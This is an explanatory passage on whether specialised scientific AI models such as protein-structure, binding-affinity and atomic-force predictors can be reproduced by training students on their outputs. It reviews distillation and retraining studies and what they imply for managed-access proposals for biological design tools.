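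*Reinforcement learning on structure-conditioned categorical diffusion for protein inverse folding* (2024) reports that another inverse-folding model improved when its developers added predicted structures from the AlphaFold database, expanding the training set from 18,000 to 100,000 structures. They wanted to compare it with Hsu and colleagues' model on equal terms, but Hsu and colleagues had not published a list of the 12 million proteins.

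Without that list of predicted training structures, other researchers can't check whether their test proteins are new to the model. *Learning Topological Representations of Protein Structure and Dynamics* reports that 214 of its 488 test items were among the model's experimental training structures, which are listed. Its authors couldn't check for overlap with the predicted structures.

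## Whether narrow, scored biological tasks are easier to copy

The chat imitators of 2023 closed none of the gap with ChatGPT on benchmarks, while SimpleFold closed about half of the gap with AlphaFold 2 on one test and a third on another. This suggests that specialised scientific models are easier to copy than chat models. There are reasonable arguments for and against this, and parts of them can be checked against four recent studies of proteins and atoms.

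### Why copying might be easier

A chat model's output is text about a subject, and good prose can hide a bad answer. A protein structure model returns the positions of a protein's atoms, which is exactly what its user wants. A student model that matched the teacher's positions for every protein would have all of the teacher's ability, however it computed them. There is also less style to copy by mistake, because coordinates have no tone.

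A single output can carry more information, too. When a language model produces the word "snow", the reader can't see that it considered "rain" more likely. A model that predicts how tightly two proteins bind usually computes one number and returns it, so there is no hidden distribution to lose. The student can train to reduce the average squared difference from the teacher's numbers:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}^{\,\text{student}}_i - \hat{y}^{\,\text{teacher}}_i\right)^2$$

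Here $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's prediction for example $i$. For such a model, imitation training and strict knowledge distillation are nearly the same. The argument doesn't apply to models that design new proteins, because they sample from many possible designs, much as a language model samples words.

Specialised models also accept a narrower range of inputs, so a training set can cover a larger share of them. Narrow training improved answers to short factual questions in 2023, but it seemed to do so by drawing out knowledge the model already had, so the gain is weak evidence that narrow abilities transfer.

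Finally, developers can use a score such as AlphaFold 2's confidence to reject bad training examples, but a paragraph of advice doesn't come with such a score.

### Why it might not be

A computed score is only a substitute for a laboratory result, so filtering by AlphaFold 2's confidence keeps the mistakes that the model makes confidently, and the student can learn them without anyone noticing. Suppose a teacher is right about 80 proteins out of 100, and its student gives the same answer for 95 of them. The student looks 95% accurate when compared with the teacher, but its true accuracy is between 75% and 85%, depending on whether its five different answers introduce mistakes or correct the teacher's. Only laboratory measurements can show which, and they are slow and expensive.

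The range of possible inputs is also wide, even though their format is narrow. A chain of 100 amino acids can have $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, different sequences. The proteins in databases are related by evolution, so a test on new proteins often contains relatives of those in the training data. A student model can do well on such a test and much worse on a protein unlike any in its training data.

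### Predictions compared with measured binding strengths

Binding affinity, the strength with which two molecules hold together, matters in drug design. For pairs of proteins, models that use both proteins' three-dimensional structures predict it better than models that use only their sequences, but most pairs have no measured structure. *Investigating Knowledge Distillation Through Neural Networks for Protein Binding Affinity Prediction* (Abbasi, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve a student model that uses only sequences by training it with a teacher model that uses structures, and compared the student with a control that used the same sequence information without a teacher. The study tested the models on 128 protein pairs with measured affinities, leaving each pair out of training before predicting its affinity.

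| | Correlation with measured affinity | Typical error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, sequences only | 0.375 | 2.712 |
| Student, sequences only | 0.481 | 2.488 |
| Teacher, structures | 0.512 | 2.445 |
| Share of the gap closed | 77% | 84% |

These shares are high, so the student came close to matching the teacher, but the teacher was itself often far off. At room temperature, an error of 2.4 kcal/mol means misjudging binding strength by a factor of about 60.

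The table also somewhat overstates the student's advantage, because it gives the best result in each category. Abbasi and colleagues tried six ways of describing sequences and four ways of describing structures, so they chose the best student from 24 combinations but the best control from only six. With the sequence description that worked best in the control, the four students averaged 0.427, a gain over the control about half as large as the headline gain. Still, the student did better than the control with the same sequence description in 23 of the 24 combinations.

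On 39 other protein pairs, the correlation rose from 0.317 without a teacher to 0.429 with one. The paper's text gives this gain as 0.172, but the difference between the two correlations is 0.112. With so few pairs, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.15, so this test alone couldn't establish that the teacher helped.

The comparison with measured values is a strength of this study, because it shows that the student does more than reproduce its teacher's predictions. But the student trained on the measured affinities as well as those predictions. It was also trained to bring its internal representations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, closer to the teacher's. A customer who receives only predictions wouldn't have the teacher's representations. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these sources, so it doesn't show how well the student would have done with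 predictions alone.

### A teacher that had seen the answer

An antibody study depended even more on access to the teacher. Antibodies recognise their targets mainly with six flexible loops, one of which varies more than the others and is especially hard to design. *ABOPD* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a model that designs this loop by starting from random positions and refining them step by step. The teacher was a version of the same model that also received the loop's true shape. The student didn't receive the shape, but learned from the teacher's corrections to the student's unfinished designs.

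On 60 test cases, the average distance between the designed loop and the natural one fell from 2.37 to 1.95 ångströms. Clashes, where parts of the loop come too close to each other, fell from 3.46% to 0.94%. The share of amino acids that matched the natural loop hardly changed, rising from 36.4% to 37.3%. This pattern fits the teacher's own performance, which was better than the starting model's at geometry but slightly worse at choosing amino acids.

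Longer and more varied pretraining had already reduced an earlier version's error from 2.79 to 2.37 ångströms without the teacher. Using the teacher produced an improvement of the same size.

Two controls received the same number of further training steps. One continued ordinary training, and the other learned from the same teacher's corrections to artificially disturbed natural loops, which is closer to conventional distillation. Both stayed near the starting model. Yang and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the teacher corrects the student's own errors. However, the successful student also kept its ordinary training objective while the distillation control did not, so the comparison changed two things at once.

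A service that returned only finished designs would give its customers none of these corrections, and the service's model wouldn't have seen the true structure either. The study therefore provides little evidence about learning from a hosted model's outputs. It also relied entirely on computed measures, and a design closer to the natural loop doesn't necessarily bind better than a quite different one.

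### Copying AlphaFold's confidence

A student can also copy a small part of what its teacher does. Melnyk, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold distillation for inverse protein design*, trained a model to estimate AlphaFold's confidence directly from a protein's sequence, without predicting the structure. AlphaFold typically takes tens of seconds per protein, even without the search for related sequences. The student takes about 0.03 seconds for a chain of roughly 1,000 amino acids, which is fast enough to use while training other models.

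One version of the student learned AlphaFold's confidence scores, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the real ones. Another version learned how closely AlphaFold's predictions matched experimental structures, with a correlation of 0.77. The first number doesn't measure biological accuracy. In Jumper and colleagues' tests, AlphaFold 2's confidence itself had a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy. If the student knows about true accuracy only through AlphaFold's confidence, the two correlations multiply:

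$$0.76 \times 0.76 \approx 0.58$$

This comparison is rough because the two studies used different proteins and calculated the correlations differently. But it illustrates how a model can reproduce a score fairly well and still be much worse at predicting the property the score stands for.

Melnyk and colleagues trained inverse-folding models by rewarding sequences that the student rated as likely to fold well. The share of amino acids matching the natural protein changed little, but the designs became more varied, by 8% to 15% in the case of ProteinMPNN. The student's rating doesn't take into account which shape the designer wants, so many different sequences can earn the reward by looking foldable.

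The student version that best matched its target scores wasn't the most useful for design, so a close match to the teacher is an imperfect measure of usefulness, even when both are measured numerically. The evaluation was also partly circular, because the paper checks example designs by having AlphaFold predict their structures. An error shared by AlphaFold and its student could go unnoticed.

The researchers acknowledge this dependence, writing that the student inherits AlphaFold's weakness on proteins with few known relatives and that AlphaFold's confidence limits how accurate the student can be. Their result supports both sides of the argument. The narrow output made it possible to build a fast and useful substitute, but it has only one of AlphaFold's functions and shares its weaknesses.

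### Students closer to the physics than expected

A student model doesn't always add its own errors to its teacher's. Evidence comes from chemistry and materials science, where researchers use models that predict the forces between atoms to simulate how materials behave. These predictions are judged against density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate enough for many purposes but slow. In *Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures and chemical domains*, Gardner, Thomas du Toit and colleagues (2025) trained small, fast students on the predictions of large, general models.

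For liquid water, the teacher's average error in each component of the force was 32 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. Three students with different designs had errors of 37, 39 and 51. All three ran at least ten times as fast as the teacher, and the least accurate ran about a hundred times as fast. Students of the same designs trained directly on the small set of DFT results were less accurate, with errors up to about three times as large. For the student that gained most, training on the teacher's outputs closed roughly nine tenths of the gap between the directly trained version and the teacher.

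The researchers also compared the students' errors with what one would expect if they were unrelated to the teacher's. In that case, the errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

$$\text{error against DFT} = \sqrt{x^2 + \lambda^2}$$

Here $x$ is the student's error relative to the teacher, and $\lambda$ is the teacher's error relative to DFT. For example, if a student differs from its teacher by 40 units and the teacher differs from DFT by 30, the student should differ from DFT by 50. The students were consistently closer to DFT than this. Where the teacher overestimated a force, the students tended to predict a lower one, which partly corrected the error.

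Gardner and colleagues don't know why. A small model may be unable to reproduce every irregularity in its teacher's predictions, and smoothing them out may remove some errors. The finding weakens the claim that a student must inherit all of its teacher's mistakes, but all three students were still less accurate than their teacher.

In other simulations, serious errors did pass from teacher to student. The researchers simulated a common organic reaction, in which an iodide ion replaces a chlorine atom in a small molecule. Both models found the correct reaction path, but as the simulations ran longer, both produced physically impossible structures. The student's average error on the test set was small and did not reveal this problem. The researchers attribute the student's failure to the teacher's poor description of atoms that come unusually close together.

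Students also became unreliable outside the range of their training. A student for hydrogen under extreme pressure agreed almost perfectly with DFT at densities covered by the data but diverged from it at higher ones. A student for porous silica gave unphysical results for silica much more porous than its training examples.

Force prediction is close to an ideal case for the argument that narrow tasks are easier to copy. The output is a set of numbers, and researchers can check the predicted forces for any new arrangement of atoms with a DFT calculation. Checking a designed protein requires a laboratory, so success with forces doesn't guarantee success in biology. The failures outside familiar conditions are also a reason for caution in biology, where researchers have fewer ways to notice them.

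### The same ability from public data

Developers can also build a similar model by retraining, which doesn't use the original model's outputs. They write their own code from the original's published description and train on the same data, if those data are public. The open versions of AlphaFold are the best-known biological examples.

OpenFold is an open recreation of AlphaFold 2. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it didn't release the code, and outsiders could use the model only through a website. Researchers complained in an open letter that the site limited them to ten submissions a day and a fixed list of small molecules. According to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), they also argued that such limits could make others spend time and money rebuilding the model. DeepMind later let academic users download the weights, but the training code remained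 unavailable (Drug Discovery Online, 2025).

Other groups did rebuild AlphaFold 3. In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium released OpenFold3's training data, code and weights, and described its performance as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the molecule types it had evaluated. The project's software page makes a more limited claim, that the preview version matches AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, and lists full parity as a goal. *OpenFold3*, a summary of the project's technical report by the software company Neurosnap, identifies structures of antibodies bound to their targets as the largest remaining gap. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* presents RosettaFold-3, another open model that narrows the gap with AlphaFold 3.

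Retraining and learning from outputs can overlap. OpenFold3 learned from about 300,000 measured structures and, according to its contributor SandboxAQ, 40 million synthetic ones. The OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3 Training Data* page confirms that the released data include predicted structures. OpenFold3's developers therefore trained it partly on some model's outputs, but this doesn't make it a copy of AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 also trained partly on its own predictions.

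Since both routes can lead to similar models, similarity is poor evidence of copying. Bayes' rule shows how poor:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid \text{similar})}{P(\text{retrained} \mid \text{similar})} = \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{retrained})} \times \frac{P(\text{similar} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{similar} \mid \text{retrained})}$$

Suppose copying and retraining seem equally likely at first. If copying would produce a similar model 90% of the time and retraining 60% of the time, finding a similar model raises the probability of copying only from 50% to 60%. If retraining would succeed just 5% of the time, it would rise to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but the successful reconstructions of AlphaFold suggest the first case is more realistic for a model trained mainly on public data.

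Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying than shared successes, but two models can also make the same mistakes without one having copied the other. For example, the errors that SimpleFold shares with ESMFold may come from ESM2, which both models use. Two models trained on the same public archive could also repeat its errors. Records of the training data are more reliable evidence, and OpenFold's developers have published theirs.

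### What managed access assumes

Some biosecurity specialists want developers to restrict access to certain biological design tools to make misuse less likely. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, proposes sorting tools into four levels of risk. It would set looser conditions for using a hosted tool than for receiving the full model.

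| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Such users with a specific project that needs it | Such users with a reason to need it |

The difference between the two columns makes sense only if a hosted interface gives away less than the weights do. In one respect it clearly does, because the operator controls how people use the tool, while someone with the weights can remove its safeguards. Carter and Butchello also suggest that operators monitor for unusual use and run additional checks on people who send very large numbers of requests.

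The looser conditions would also be harder to justify if users could train an equivalent model on the outputs, because the ability would no longer be confined to the server. Hosting would still have some value, because most users have no interest in training their own model, and the operator would keep its control over those users.

The evidence doesn't settle whether this assumption is right. The protein models trained on AlphaFold's predictions show that a teacher's outputs can improve a student, but DeepMind had published those predictions for anyone to use. In the binding-affinity and antibody studies, the researchers built the teachers themselves and used information that a hosted service would normally keep private. Melnyk and colleagues copied a score, not the ability to predict structures, and the work on atomic forces wasn't about biology. None of these experiments tested a student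 limited to what a restricted service returns, and none involved the kinds of tools those restrictions are meant for, so they don't show whether hosting protects a model.

Hosting also does not prevent retraining. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user with enough computing power can create an equivalent model if the code and training data are public, so they treat access to data as another point of control. That control would not help with a model trained on data that are already public, as most of AlphaFold's were. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) places more weight on verifying users than on inspecting outputs, which affects who receives outputs but not who can retrain a model.

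Rivera, who wrote for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, considers managed access the wrong measure for current tools. Universities develop many of these tools and often can't afford to host them, and researchers need the weights to adapt models to their own problems. Protein designers also point out that finding a design that works still takes extensive laboratory testing, so a model's output is less of a finished product than people who argue that copying is easy assume. Rivera expects this to change as designs become more reliable, and recommends public computing facilities that could host riskier models in future.

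Most leading biological AI tools were already openly available when Halstead surveyed the field in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, under a US executive order that has since been rescinded. Many groups in different countries had developed them at relatively low cost. If anyone can download a model's weights, being able to learn its abilities from its outputs as well makes no difference to access.
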